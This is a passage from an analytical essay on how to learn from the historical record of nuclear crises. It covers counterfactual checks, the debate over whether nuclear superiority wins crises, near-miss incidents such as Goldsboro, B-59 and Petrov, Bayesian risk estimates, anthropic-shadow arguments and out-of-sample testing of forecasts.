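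King and Zeng propose two checks on a counterfactual, neither of which uses the outcomes. The first is whether the counterfactual lies inside the convex hull of the data. With two variables, each past case is like a nail in a cork board, and the hull is like a rubber band stretched around all the nails. Judging a counterfactual inside the band requires interpolation between known cases, while judging one outside it requires extrapolation. The second check is how far the counterfactual is from each past case. To measure this distance, they divide the difference on each variable by that variable's range, then average the results. They then calculate the share of cases that are closer to the counterfactual than roughly the average distance between any two cases in the data.

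When they tried this on data about democracy, Poland reverting to autocracy in 1990 fell inside the hull, and Canada becoming an autocracy in 1996 fell outside. They then switched every full democracy to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy, one country and year at a time. About 54 percent of the switches to autocracy fell inside the hull, but only 18 percent of the switches to democracy did. The record can therefore be a better guide to one change than to its reverse. Something similar probably holds for the forty crises, because the 36 cases of restraint may well include some that resemble each strike, but the four strikes can't resemble all 36.

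Their other example concerns a policy recommendation. Doyle and Sambanis (2000) had studied 124 civil wars and found that the odds of successful peacebuilding were 23 times higher with a large, many-sided United Nations operation. There were seven such operations. King and Zeng asked what would have happened in each war with the opposite decision about the UN, and none of these counterfactuals fell inside the hull. On average, only 1.3 percent of the data lay near them. They then let the effect of an operation vary with the length of the war, which the original theory gave no reason to rule out. The two models made almost the same predictions about what had happened in all but six wars, but their counterfactual predictions were almost unrelated.

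Geometry accounts for part of that result. A counterfactual in which the UN intervenes lies inside the hull only if its other features fall within the hull formed by the seven wars where the UN did intervene. The model had ten control variables, and seven points enclose no volume in ten dimensions. Likewise, four strikes enclose no volume once a crisis has four or more continuous features. The test is stricter still when every feature is yes-or-no, because a counterfactual then falls inside the hull only if the data include a crisis with the same features and the same action.

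The strictness of the convex hull test gives modelers an incentive to drop variables, because doing so brings more counterfactuals inside the hull. But a dropped variable may have affected both the choice and the outcome, so an answer can pass the test and still be wrong. An answer that fails the test can still be right if the modeler knows the true form of the relationship, as astronomers do when they predict eclipses. Nobody knows the true form for crises. Even the direction of the effect is disputed, since the deterrence model predicts that firmness lowers the risk of war and the spiral model predicts that it raises it.

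### Do larger nuclear arsenals win crises?

The longest-running argument about nuclear crises depends on a comparison between groups with almost no overlap. Kroenig argues that a state with more nuclear weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it will accept a greater risk of one and its opponent is more likely to give way. In his data, the state with the larger arsenal achieved its basic goals 53 percent of the time, and the state with the smaller one 15 percent. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he reports that superior states are more than ten times as likely to succeed. The raw rates differ only by a factor of about three and a half, so the rest of that gap presumably comes from the statistical model.

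In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part II*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) analyzed more than 200 compellent threats and reached the opposite conclusion. Nuclear-armed states got their way about 20 percent of the time, and other states more than 30 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are a poor tool for taking things. For example, if Pakistan attacked Indian forces in Kashmir with nuclear weapons, it might ruin the land it wanted. If it threatened New Delhi instead, India could doubt that Pakistan would accept the consequences for territory it had lived without for decades.

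They also thought Kroenig's own cases supported them, because the superior side had won only 10 of the 20 crises, no better than a coin flip. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, Kroenig (2013) replied that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, since in many crises neither side achieves its goals. By his count, a superior state succeeded in 55 percent of the 20 crises and an inferior state in 20 percent. He is right about the comparison, but those percentages may not measure the effect of having more weapons.

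The two sides were also counting different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that some of Kroenig's victories, such as the American one in the Taiwan Strait in 1996, were successes for deterrence and had nothing to do with extracting concessions. Kroenig answered that the two are hard to tell apart, even in the Cuban crisis. That difficulty is a good reason to keep both kinds of success in the data, but a government that wants to know whether superiority will help it extract concessions still needs to separate them.

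In an earlier post on the blog The Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) criticized the compellent-threat data themselves. Hardly any variable in Sechser and Fuhrmann's published table predicted whether a threat would work, and where their appendix did show an effect, weaker states tended to do better. He took this as a sign of bad coding. But the result could also arise if weak states threaten strong ones only when they expect to succeed. This kind of selection into crises also misled researchers studying deterrence. Kroenig thought the appendix had ruled it out. The surprising pattern alone can't show which explanation is right, and rereading a random sample of the cases would be a better test of the coding.

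#### Two crises that separate the two kinds of strength

Higgins and colleagues had already weakened Kroenig's result by correcting its standard errors. They also found that the state with more nuclear weapons almost always had the stronger conventional forces too, a problem that no correction to the standard errors can fix. The only exceptions were the crises over Angola and Afghanistan, and even those disappeared when each state's type of government was added. Most of the states with the larger arsenal were democracies with the stronger conventional forces. Isolating the effect of their larger arsenals would require comparing them with democracies that had the stronger conventional forces but the smaller arsenal, and the data contain none.

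A regression will still estimate separate effects for nuclear and conventional strength, but the estimates depend on how the analyst measures conventional strength. Kroenig's model used each state's share of the pair's total capabilities. When Higgins and colleagues recorded only which state had more than half, the p-value for nuclear superiority rose from 0.04 to 0.38 with the same type of standard error. The Angolan war was the only crisis whose removal had made nuclear superiority significant in their earlier test. It was also one of the two crises that could help distinguish nuclear from conventional strength.

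*Threading the Needle* (2025) makes this overlap problem more serious. It argues that a nuclear power can sometimes coerce another by threatening a limited conventional victory, and that nuclear superiority plays only a restricted part. If so, an estimate of the effect of nuclear superiority would also include the effect of conventional strength.

Higgins and colleagues also disputed particular codings. The data included France in the 1961 Berlin Wall crisis with a nuclear arsenal of zero, and listed Israel as having a nuclear arsenal in the 1967 Six-Day War, though American intelligence thought it had no such weapons yet. Kroenig had also changed two outcomes from the ICB data, the 1969 Sino-Soviet border conflict from a stalemate to a Soviet victory and Korea in 1950 from a Soviet victory to a stalemate. Both changes favored his hypothesis, because the Soviet Union had the larger arsenal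 in 1969 and the smaller one in 1950.

A reanalysis of Kroenig's data used a method for missing data to test how much these coding choices mattered. It treated each disputed value as uncertain, assigned the corrected value a probability of being right, drew 200 datasets at random and combined the results. Giving each correction a 5 percent probability was enough to raise the p-value of the superiority result above 0.10. With the Indian and Pakistani arsenals left as Kroenig had coded them, the probability needed was about 20 percent. When the only correction was to restore the two original ICB outcomes, it was about 50 percent.

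The 5 percent figure is less damning than it sounds, because the p-value was already 0.07 before any recoding. A small change raises it past 0.10, but that doesn't mean superiority has no effect. Some estimated effects had confidence intervals running from almost zero to an 80-percentage-point increase in the chance of victory. The method is more useful for showing which disputed codings the result depends on, and anyone building a crisis model could apply it before arguing about individual historical judgments.

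Kroenig had defended his study before their draft appeared. He acknowledged that he could have drawn stronger conclusions from thousands of nuclear crises or randomly assigned arsenals, but argued that some questions are important enough to deserve "a best answer, even if we can't have a perfect answer." Sechser and Fuhrmann had found no significant effect when they credited each state with its allies' weapons. Kroenig objected to this method because the United States had worked against its allies Britain and France in the Suez crisis of 1956. He preferred to drop states with a nuclear-armed protector, and reported that his main findings held. When Higgins and colleagues dropped Britain and France and used the corrected standard errors, the effect was no longer significant. These data can't separate the effect of a larger arsenal from the effect of the other advantages that usually came with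 it.

Scholars disagree about the nuclear balance even in a single crisis. *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019) disputes the judgment in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* that the United States had no military incentive to use nuclear weapons first in the 1962 Cuban crisis. In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) draw on the same crisis to argue that advocates of nuclear superiority confuse weapons meant to prevent an attack with tools for winning concessions.

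A learned policy also has a problem that better coding wouldn't fix, because no government can choose superiority in the middle of a crisis. A government could decide to build more weapons over ten years, but its rivals might build more too, and both decisions would affect which crises occurred. Changing a state from "inferior" to "superior" in a regression holds the rivals' weapons and the set of crises fixed.

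### The air strike on Cuba

The weighting method has no comparable cases for the strike that Kennedy rejected, because no nuclear-armed state had ever bombed another's nuclear missiles. Historians often face questions of this kind, and some refuse to answer. *Altered Pasts reviewed by Cass R. Sunstein* quotes the historian Richard Evans as saying that in the effort to understand, counterfactuals "aren't any real use at all."

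Historians who draw lessons from the Cuban missile crisis use counterfactuals, whether or not they state them. Crediting the blockade with avoiding war, for example, implies that war was more likely without it. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1991 that researchers with few cases should state such claims openly and defend them. In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for judging them. A good counterfactual should be clear and logically coherent, fit the historical facts, established theory and statistical patterns, and have implications that can be checked.

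Many claims about "the air strike" fail the test of clarity because they leave out what the strike is being compared with and when it would have happened. The alternative might be the blockade, doing nothing or the trade that ended the crisis. *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography* recommends using counterfactuals to specify which alternative a causal claim refers to. The date matters because Khrushchev's position changed during the crisis. By October 25, he was telling his colleagues that the missiles might have to leave Cuba in return for a promise not to invade. A strike on October 27 would therefore have hit a government that was ready to settle, which was not yet the case on October 23.

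Historical consistency means changing as little of the past as possible. The air strike meets this criterion well, since Kennedy already had a plan for it. Coherence is harder to achieve. King and Zeng quote the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, who warned that "'surgical' counterfactuals are no more realistic than surgical air strikes." For example, if the imagined Kennedy strikes because he is bolder, he might also have sent American forces to rescue the failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and then there might have been no missiles to bomb. It is safer to imagine the same president with one different belief, such as more faith in his air force's ability to destroy every missile.

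Knowledge of the Soviet forces changed the most. After the Cold War, Soviet veterans and archives confirmed what McCone could not, that nuclear warheads had reached the island. They included around a hundred tactical warheads for use against an invasion fleet or troops on the beaches. About 40,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, some four times the American estimate at the time. These discoveries should have greatly changed the estimate for the option that Kennedy rejected, but they did not change the recorded outcome of the crisis, so a model's entry for 1962 would look the same before and after them.

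An analyst can estimate the risk that a US strike on Cuba would have led to general war by splitting the path into steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike had a 60 percent chance of leading to an invasion, an invasion a 20 percent chance of a Soviet nuclear attack on the troops, and that attack a 50 percent chance of general war. Multiplying these gives a risk of 6 percent. Before the discovery that Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons, an analyst might have put the middle step close to zero. With 30, 5 and 20 percent the risk is 0.3 percent, and with 90, 50 and 80 percent it is 36 percent. Reasonable people could defend either set of numbers, and the estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

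Tetlock and Belkin's last test is useful for the middle step, where archives can narrow the range of estimates. If Moscow was determined to keep control of its weapons, the archives should contain orders to that effect, and they do. On October 22 Moscow told its commander in Cuba to repel an attack without using nuclear weapons, and on October 27 it repeated that he needed its permission to use them. These orders count against the highest estimates, but they can't rule out nuclear use, because officers under bombardment and cut off from Moscow might have disobeyed, or Moscow might have changed its mind once Soviet soldiers were dying.

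We can use facts learned later to estimate what a strike would have done, but we should judge Kennedy's choice only by the information he had. Levy, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Inference*, points out that politicians exploit this difference. Four years after voting to authorize war in Iraq, Hillary Clinton said she would have voted otherwise had she known then what she had since learned. Sechser avoids using hindsight in this way by keeping threats in his dataset even if they now look like bluffs, since the leaders who received them couldn't be sure. A learned policy's inputs should likewise be limited to what was known at the time, but the person evaluating its advice should use everything discovered since.

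### What a game model adds

Game theory is a more formal way to reason about the options leaders didn't take. A game model lists who moves when, what each side wants and what each believes about the other. It also includes the untaken actions, because each player chooses by considering what would follow from the alternatives.

Consider a government that has made a demand and met firm but limited resistance. It can settle, or escalate in the hope that the other side will back down. Let G be what it gains over settling if the other side gives way, L what it loses compared with settling if the other side fights, and q the chance that the other side fights. Escalating is worthwhile when

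q < G / (G + L)

If the loss from a war is nine times the gain from the opponent backing down, a government that follows the rule presses on only when it puts q, the chance that the opponent will fight, below 10 percent. In July 1914, Austria-Hungary pressed on because it still didn't expect Russia to fight, even after seeing Russia's partial mobilization. In October 1962, Khrushchev came to expect that the Americans would fight, and he looked for a settlement. The same rule fits both decisions, with different beliefs, so a historian can search the archives for what changed each government's estimate of q. An air strike can't simply replace the blockade in the model, because the blockade left Khrushchev a way to stop before anyone was killed, and a strike would have changed both his choices and what he stood to lose from each.

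The model's conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions, however. A modeler who infers G and L from what leaders did, and then uses them to explain what leaders did, is arguing in a circle. Austria-Hungary's avoidance of mediation in 1914 is equally consistent with a government that wanted a wider war and one that didn't believe Russia would intervene. Those two governments would have responded differently to an earlier and clearer Russian warning, so we can't tell from the observed choice what such a warning would have achieved. The modeler can instead assume preferences in advance and test the model on many cases, but then any advice drawn from it for a particular crisis depends on whether those preferences fit that crisis.

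Many games also have more than one equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs that neither side has a reason to abandon. The defender may then give way in one equilibrium and resist in another, with no basis in the model for predicting which will happen. Even where a model gives a single answer, as Signorino and Tarar's did about Berlin, a different but equally plausible game structure might have given another.

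A modeler can at least check whether the recommendation holds under other reasonable assumptions. Suppose analysts put q between 5 and 30 percent and judge war to be 5 to 100 times as bad as the gain is good. Escalation is then the better choice only if q is below a threshold, which falls from about 17 percent to 1 percent as the estimated harm of war rises. Some values in those ranges favor escalation and others favor settlement, so anyone presenting the recommendation should also state the values of q, G and L used.

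## Using near-misses and allowing for survival

On January 24, 1961, an American bomber lost a wing over North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell near Goldsboro. One came down largely intact and did not explode, though five of its six failsafe devices had failed. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists the accident among 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war.

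Goldsboro was a near-miss, an event that could have led to war or nuclear use but did not. Someone adding it to a model's training data could label it a success, because the sixth safety device worked, or a failure, because a system with six layers of protection ended up depending on one. The label matters a good deal because no crisis between nuclear-armed states has ended in a nuclear exchange, so near-misses are the closest thing to positive examples in the record.

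Organizations with few accidents have long had this difficulty. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz observed that when a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that the danger is real and that the airline can handle it. They recommended studying many details of such events besides the outcome, from several points of view, and imagining how the events might have gone differently. They also warned that everyone in an organization can come to share a wrong interpretation.

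People tend to treat a near-miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, some of them from NASA, to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. Only the outcome differed between versions of the story. When the spacecraft developed a fault and survived by luck, participants rated the manager nearly as highly as when nothing went wrong, and more highly than when the same fault destroyed the craft.

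In another of their experiments, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive through bad weather or wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive. They already had figures for the danger, so its earlier survival should have made little difference.

The label can also push people the other way. In later experiments on hurricanes and oil drilling, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people took more risk when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

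A model that learns only from outcomes resembles the participants who kept driving, because it counts every near-miss as another case without a war. But unlike the participants, the model has not been given the true odds, so a harmless ending should lower its estimate of the risk somewhat. How much lower depends on which events are on the list, how close each one came to war, and whether the people who compiled the list could have survived to record a different ending.

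### What gets onto a list of near-misses

The best-known list of nuclear near-misses is *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), from the London research institute Chatham House. It describes 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which, by its criteria for inclusion, governments or officers contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgment or misperception. The incidents include a training tape that American warning officers mistook for an attack in 1979, a Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995, and the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999.

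Under this rule, Lewis and colleagues leave out weapons accidents such as Goldsboro. They also leave out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because both sides seem to have escalated as a deliberate hedge rather than through misperception. The report focuses on how prudent individuals prevented nuclear use, and one of its main findings is that individual judgment, often in breach of protocol, has done so several times. That may be true, but a list that favors cases of prudent judgment can't show how often such judgment prevents war.

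Baum and colleagues searched much more widely, looking for historical incidents of each of 14 ways in which a nuclear war could start. One of their 60 entries is the atomic bombings of 1945, which were a nuclear war, so at most 59 are near-misses. Some of those were remote from nuclear war. For example, the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo bought an Australian ranch in the hope of mining uranium, and the Islamic State tried to acquire "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. Baum and colleagues did not score how close each incident came to nuclear war, because they thought any number would be largely guesswork and experts disagree.

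They also caution that the count for each scenario partly reflects how hard they looked. They expect to have found a large share of the incidents involving the United States, which is relatively open about its nuclear history. A model trained on the list could therefore learn to treat American equipment as unusually prone to false alarms. The classification also has errors. It lists no accidents on foreign soil because it puts the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed American bomber at Thule, in Danish-ruled Greenland, under home soil.

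The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote *The Limits of Safety* (1993) for a different purpose, to test two theories of accidents, and the book gives no count of near-misses that an analyst could put into a formula. According to high reliability theory, careful organizations with good training and backup systems can run dangerous technology safely. Normal accidents theory holds that some failures in complex, tightly linked systems will combine in ways nobody foresaw, and that backups can add to the complexity. Sagan searched the archives of American nuclear command for safety failures. Its record included no accidental war, which made it a hard case for normal accidents theory.

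Sagan found many near-misses. On October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an intruder that turned out to be a bear set off an alarm at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong klaxon sounded, and the crews of nuclear-armed aircraft headed for the runway before someone stopped them. Sagan took such episodes as support for normal accidents theory. A defender of high reliability theory can answer that somebody did stop the aircraft, so the episode raises the same problem as Goldsboro.

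All these lists depend on a threshold for what counts as a near-miss. During the Cold War, American officers held a Missile Display Conference whenever a sensor reading needed evaluation. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the *Appendix and Supplement* to their study of inadvertent nuclear war, report between 43 and 255 of these conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. Counting each one as a near-miss would add hundreds of cases. For the same years, Lewis and colleagues list three American or Soviet false alarms and one Soviet scare over a NATO exercise.

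The political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that a better list of close calls, even a biased and incomplete one, can help set a lower bound on nuclear risk, because there have presumably been more close calls than are publicly known. The list does set a lower bound on the number of close calls, but it sets one on the risk of war only if the calls on it really were close.

### Luck or prudence

In *"On the brink"—really?*, Tertrais (2017) examines 37 alleged close calls, 12 of them technical incidents, and concludes that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons have been responsible and careful, so luck is not needed to explain the absence of nuclear war since 1945.

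Some of the evidence Baum and colleagues collected supports him. Pakistan reportedly moved nuclear weapons out of storage during the Kargil war, but General Pervez Musharraf later wrote that the country's nuclear delivery system was not yet operational. Dick Cheney, then the American defense secretary, commissioned a study of nuclear options against Iraq's army in 1990 and said he had only been curious.

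Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. On that view, nine of the 13 Chatham House incidents should come off the list, leaving four from October and November 1962. President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union in 1962 at "between one in three and even", but Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, questions how serious even that threat was.

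Benoît Pelopidas, who helped write the Chatham House report, thinks that scholars undercount luck. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he points out that political and military leaders have long acknowledged its role. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy in 1962, attributed the peaceful outcome to "plain dumb luck". Pelopidas calls an escape lucky when the controls meant to secure it played no part, or when it happened because they failed, for example because an officer disobeyed an order. His earlier article, *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, since people who believe a crisis is manageable have less reason to avoid one.

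Both sides agree that individuals often behaved prudently, but they disagree about whether others in the same post would have done the same. If nearly every officer would have held back, the prudence came from the training and the system, and we can expect more of it; if only a few would have, the outcome depended on who happened to be on duty. The record contains one officer per incident, so it can't settle this. Realistic drills could provide some evidence of how often other officers follow a mistaken order or believe a false warning, though officers who suspect a drill may behave differently.

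### A submarine and a satellite

In late October 1962 the Soviet submarine B-59 was near Cuba and had been unable to contact Moscow for two days. The US Navy, unaware that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, dropped practice depth charges to force it to surface. By some accounts the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo. He then consulted the second captain, Vasili Arkhipov, and the political officer, and surfaced.

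In the version that the magazine Nautilus and many others repeat, the other two senior officers wanted to fire at an American aircraft carrier and Arkhipov vetoed it. Baum and colleagues report that the submarine's communications officer remembered it differently. He said that Arkhipov did help calm the captain and that there was some danger of an accident, but that the crew was never close to launching on purpose. The sources also disagree on whether the crew could have fired without orders. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) states that the crews of all four Soviet submarines on the mission had that authority.

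An analyst can handle such a dispute by labeling the incident with a probability of launch. She might give the veto story a 30 percent chance of being true and, if it is true, a one in three chance that a different second captain would have agreed to fire. If the communications officer is right, she puts the chance of a launch at 1 percent. The label is then 0.3 × 0.33 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 11 percent. A colleague who gives the veto story only a 5 percent chance would enter less than 3 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the two analysts disagree about whether the veto story is true, and new testimony could narrow that disagreement.

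The record of the September 1983 incident has a different kind of gap. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet warning center, when its satellite system reported incoming American missiles. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), Petrov assumed a malfunction and chose not to pass on the warning. If he had passed it on, his superiors would have alerted leaders, including General Secretary Yuri Andropov, who were convinced that the Reagan administration meant to fight and win a nuclear war.

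Few people dispute that Petrov judged the alarm to be false, but there is disagreement about what would have happened if he had not. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have decided to use nuclear weapons on data from a single system, and that confirmation from ground radar and other sources was necessary. Governments have an interest in saying so, but the point is reasonable. The radars would have found no missiles, so even if the alarm had reached Andropov, it might have been recognized as false within minutes. But Andropov might also have been frightened and thought he didn't have time to wait. Archival records could one day settle what Savitsky ordered, but they can't show how Andropov would have responded to a warning he never received.

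A single label of success or failure hides all this, so recording how far each incident got is more informative. In Barrett and colleagues' model, an American false alarm leads to a launch only if it passes from the Missile Display Conference to a Threat Assessment Conference, then to a Missile Attack Conference that includes the president, and the president then decides to launch. A false alarm that stops at the second stage is a failure of the sensors and the first check, a success for the second check, and no evidence about the president. Labeled this way, Petrov's alarm is a failure of the satellite and a success for Petrov, with no entry for the radar check or the leadership.

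This shows which step we know least about. Suppose that of 100 false alarms, ten pass the first check, one of those passes the second, and the leaders reject it. The estimated pass rate is 10 percent for each of the first two checks, based on 100 and ten cases respectively. The estimate for the leaders is based on one case, and a single refusal is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with leaders who would launch up to 95 percent of the time.

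### Thirteen near-misses and no war

Analysts who want an overall figure sometimes treat near-misses as repeated trials of the same gamble. Imagine that the 13 Chatham House incidents were independent and that each had the same unknown chance p of ending in nuclear use. A uniform prior treats every value of p as equally likely at the start. The chance that all 13 pass harmlessly is (1 − p)¹³, so the updated distribution is proportional to that expression, and with n near-misses

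mean risk = 1/(n + 2) = 1/15, or about 7 percent

95 percent upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)) = 1 − 0.05^(1/14), or about 19 percent

The upper bound differs slightly from the earlier one for crises without a nuclear exchange because the uniform prior counts as one extra harmless case.

The incidents were not independent, since three of the 13 happened in October 1962. Counting those three as one leaves 11, which raises the mean to about 8 percent and the bound to 22 percent. Changing the list or the prior has a much larger effect. In the table below, 59 is the number of near-misses that Baum and colleagues list, 37 is Tertrais's number, and 2 is the number of incidents on which the statistician Spencer Graves demonstrated his own method. The Jeffreys prior is the other common way to express ignorance. The skeptical prior represents someone who starts with an estimate of 1 percent and is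 as confident in it as if it came from a hundred earlier near-misses.

| Near-misses without nuclear use | Mean risk of each (uniform prior) | 95% upper bound (uniform prior) | Mean risk of each (Jeffreys prior) | Mean risk of each (skeptical prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 63% | 17% | 1.0% |
| 13 | 6.7% | 19% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| 37 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 59 | 1.6% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

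The estimates in the table fall as the number of near-misses rises, because the calculation counts each near-miss only as a case in which nothing happened. Oddly, this means that a researcher who uncovers dozens of forgotten near-misses makes each one look safer, and a critic who removes most of them as harmless makes the rest look more dangerous.

But a longer list also means that near-misses come more often. With the uniform prior, the chance of at least one nuclear use in the next n near-misses is n/(2n + 1), which is 48 percent for the next 13 and just under 50 percent for the next 59. With the Jeffreys prior, it is about 29 percent in both cases. So if the coming decades bring as many near-misses as the past ones did, the estimated total danger under either prior hardly depends on whether there were 13 or 59. It depends mostly on the choice of prior. The skeptic's estimate rises with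 the count, from 10 percent for 13 near-misses to 27 percent for 59. Discovering more near-misses therefore raises the estimated danger mainly for people who already have some independent idea of how dangerous each one is.

The same caution applies to larger calculations. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2013) considers three routes to nuclear war over 66 years: a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates. Using Bayes's theorem, Lundgren found an expected probability of nuclear war above 50 percent for the whole period. Spread evenly, 50 percent over 66 years is about 1 percent a year. Readers should check which priors went into this estimate before being alarmed by it.

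All of this treats a near-miss as just another harmless case. The engineer Martin Hellman compares a near-miss to a tossed coin that teeters on its edge before it falls, where an observer learns more from the teetering than from the side the coin lands on. Graves's method is meant to use that extra information. It models the time between listed incidents and requires someone to judge how likely a repeat of each would be to end in nuclear war. When someone objected that this was rank speculation, Graves replied that refusing to speculate in practice means treating the probability as negligible, which is also speculation.

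He has a point, but the estimate then depends mostly on the judgments. In 2008 Hellman estimated the yearly risk that a crisis like the Cuban one would lead to full-scale war between Russia and the United States. As Baum and colleagues describe it, he used the historical record to estimate a rate of 0.06 triggering events a year and a one-in-three chance that such an event becomes a crisis. There was no record for the two remaining steps, first use of a nuclear weapon and escalation to full-scale war, so he let the probability of each range from 10 to 50 percent. Multiplying the four numbers gives a yearly risk between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. The 25-fold range comes entirely from the two guesses. The historical evidence is also limited to three triggering events, and Baum and colleagues note that with slightly different luck there could have been one or five.

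### Histories that nobody survived to read

Everyone who studies this record lives in a world that has had no large nuclear war. Survivorship bias is the distortion that arises when only survivors can study the record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) describes its most extreme form. The paper, which is about asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, argues that observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of any catastrophe that leaves no observers.

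One can derive the effect by counting histories. Imagine 1,000 possible histories of the nuclear age, each with a 20 percent chance of nuclear war, and suppose that nine wars in ten leave nobody able to keep records. War breaks out in 200 histories, and 20 of those still have historians, as do the 800 peaceful ones. Of the 820 histories with historians, only 20 have a war in the record, or 2.4 percent, although the true risk was 20 percent. In general, if P is the chance of war and s the chance that a war leaves someone to record it, the share is

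Ps / (1 − P + Ps)

The share approaches zero as s does, whatever P is. At s = 0, historians could exist only if there had been no war, so they would always find that there was none.

Near-misses are underrepresented in surviving histories for the same reason. Suppose half of the 1,000 histories are due to have five near-misses and the other half 20, and each near-miss has a 10 percent chance of causing a war that nobody survives. About 295 histories from the first group and 61 from the second reach the present. The full set was due to average 12.5 near-misses per history, but the surviving histories average about 7.6. Baum and colleagues cite this kind of selection as one reason to think the true risk of nuclear war is higher than the historical frequency suggests.

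Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that there are histories nobody could observe but argues that they don't bias estimates from the historical record. An example shows how that could be right. In 1955, an analyst thinks it equally likely that the risk of a war with no survivors over the coming decades is 1 percent or 50 percent. Out of 1,000 worlds with the lower risk, 990 would survive, compared with 500 out of 1,000 with the higher risk. If she is still alive at the end, her survival is evidence for the lower risk because it was more likely in the safer worlds. By the ordinary rules of probability, she should now give the lower risk a probability of 990/1,490, or 66 percent.

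Someone who believes in the shadow would tell her to ignore that evidence, since she couldn't have observed anything else, and stay at 50 percent. An example from the philosopher John Leslie makes this advice look strange. Fifty marksmen in a firing squad shoot at a prisoner, and he finds himself alive. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

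Surviving histories do have calmer records than the average history, so the counting above is correct. But the analyst wants to know how risky her own world is, not the average across all histories. For that she needs the probability of her whole record, including survival, under each level of risk. Correcting for the shadow means dividing that probability by the chance of survival at that level of risk, which removes the evidence that survival provides.

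Thomas's side of the argument looks stronger, and a modeler has no good reason to apply the correction by default. A defender of the correction can say that the analyst of 1955 is a special case because she was already alive and might have died, whereas someone born in 1990 would never have existed if there had been a war in 1962. But this reply depends on contested views about how people should reason from their own existence. It also has the awkward consequence that two colleagues with the same archives and starting beliefs would have to disagree about the risk of nuclear war because one of them was born earlier.

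The correction can matter considerably for the 13 near-misses. If every nuclear use would have left no one to read the record, the full correction divides (1 − p)¹³ by itself, so the record gives no information about p. The mean risk under the uniform prior then goes from 7 percent back to 50 percent, its value before any data. If half of all nuclear uses would have left no readers, the corrected mean is about 11 percent.

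Even half seems far too high for this list. A single torpedo fired near Cuba or a nuclear strike in Kashmir could have killed enormous numbers of people, and either might have led to something worse, but in most versions of those events historians would still have been around to write about them. We can therefore treat the absence of such strikes from the record as ordinary evidence, without a theory about observers.

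## Testing forecasts on later crises

A model can fit past crises closely and still be useless for forecasting the next one. Signorino and Tarar's 93 percent success rate, for example, was measured almost entirely on the crises used to fit their model. A flexible enough method could reach 100 percent by memorizing the outcomes. An out-of-sample test avoids this problem by testing the model on cases that were not used to build it.

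### Splitting the record by date

The simplest way to test forecasts on later crises is to choose a date, fit the model to everything before it and score its forecasts on everything after it. The modeler must use only the earlier data to make every choice, including which variables to use and how high a forecast must be to count as an alarm. A modeler who tries twenty versions on the later period and publishes the best one has in effect used that period for fitting too, so comparing versions requires a third period. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), which forecasts armed conflict in small squares of African territory, uses 1990–2011 for training, 2012–14 for validation and 2015–17 for the final test.

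Testing on a random fifth of the rows overstates the model's skill, though it is easier to set up. If a crisis lasts a year and fills twelve monthly rows, the chance that all twelve land on the same side of the split is 0.8¹² + 0.2¹², or about 7 percent. Otherwise the model trains on some months of the crisis and is tested on the others, so it only has to recognize a crisis from its training data. Assigning whole crises at random prevents this, but the model can still train on crises that came after the ones it is tested on. It could "forecast" the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan after training on data from their 2001–02 crisis. *Agentic Trading* (2026), which covers financial trading by language models, warns that a model that looks strong under a random split can do much worse when the test follows the order of events.

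### Forty-two crises among a million rows

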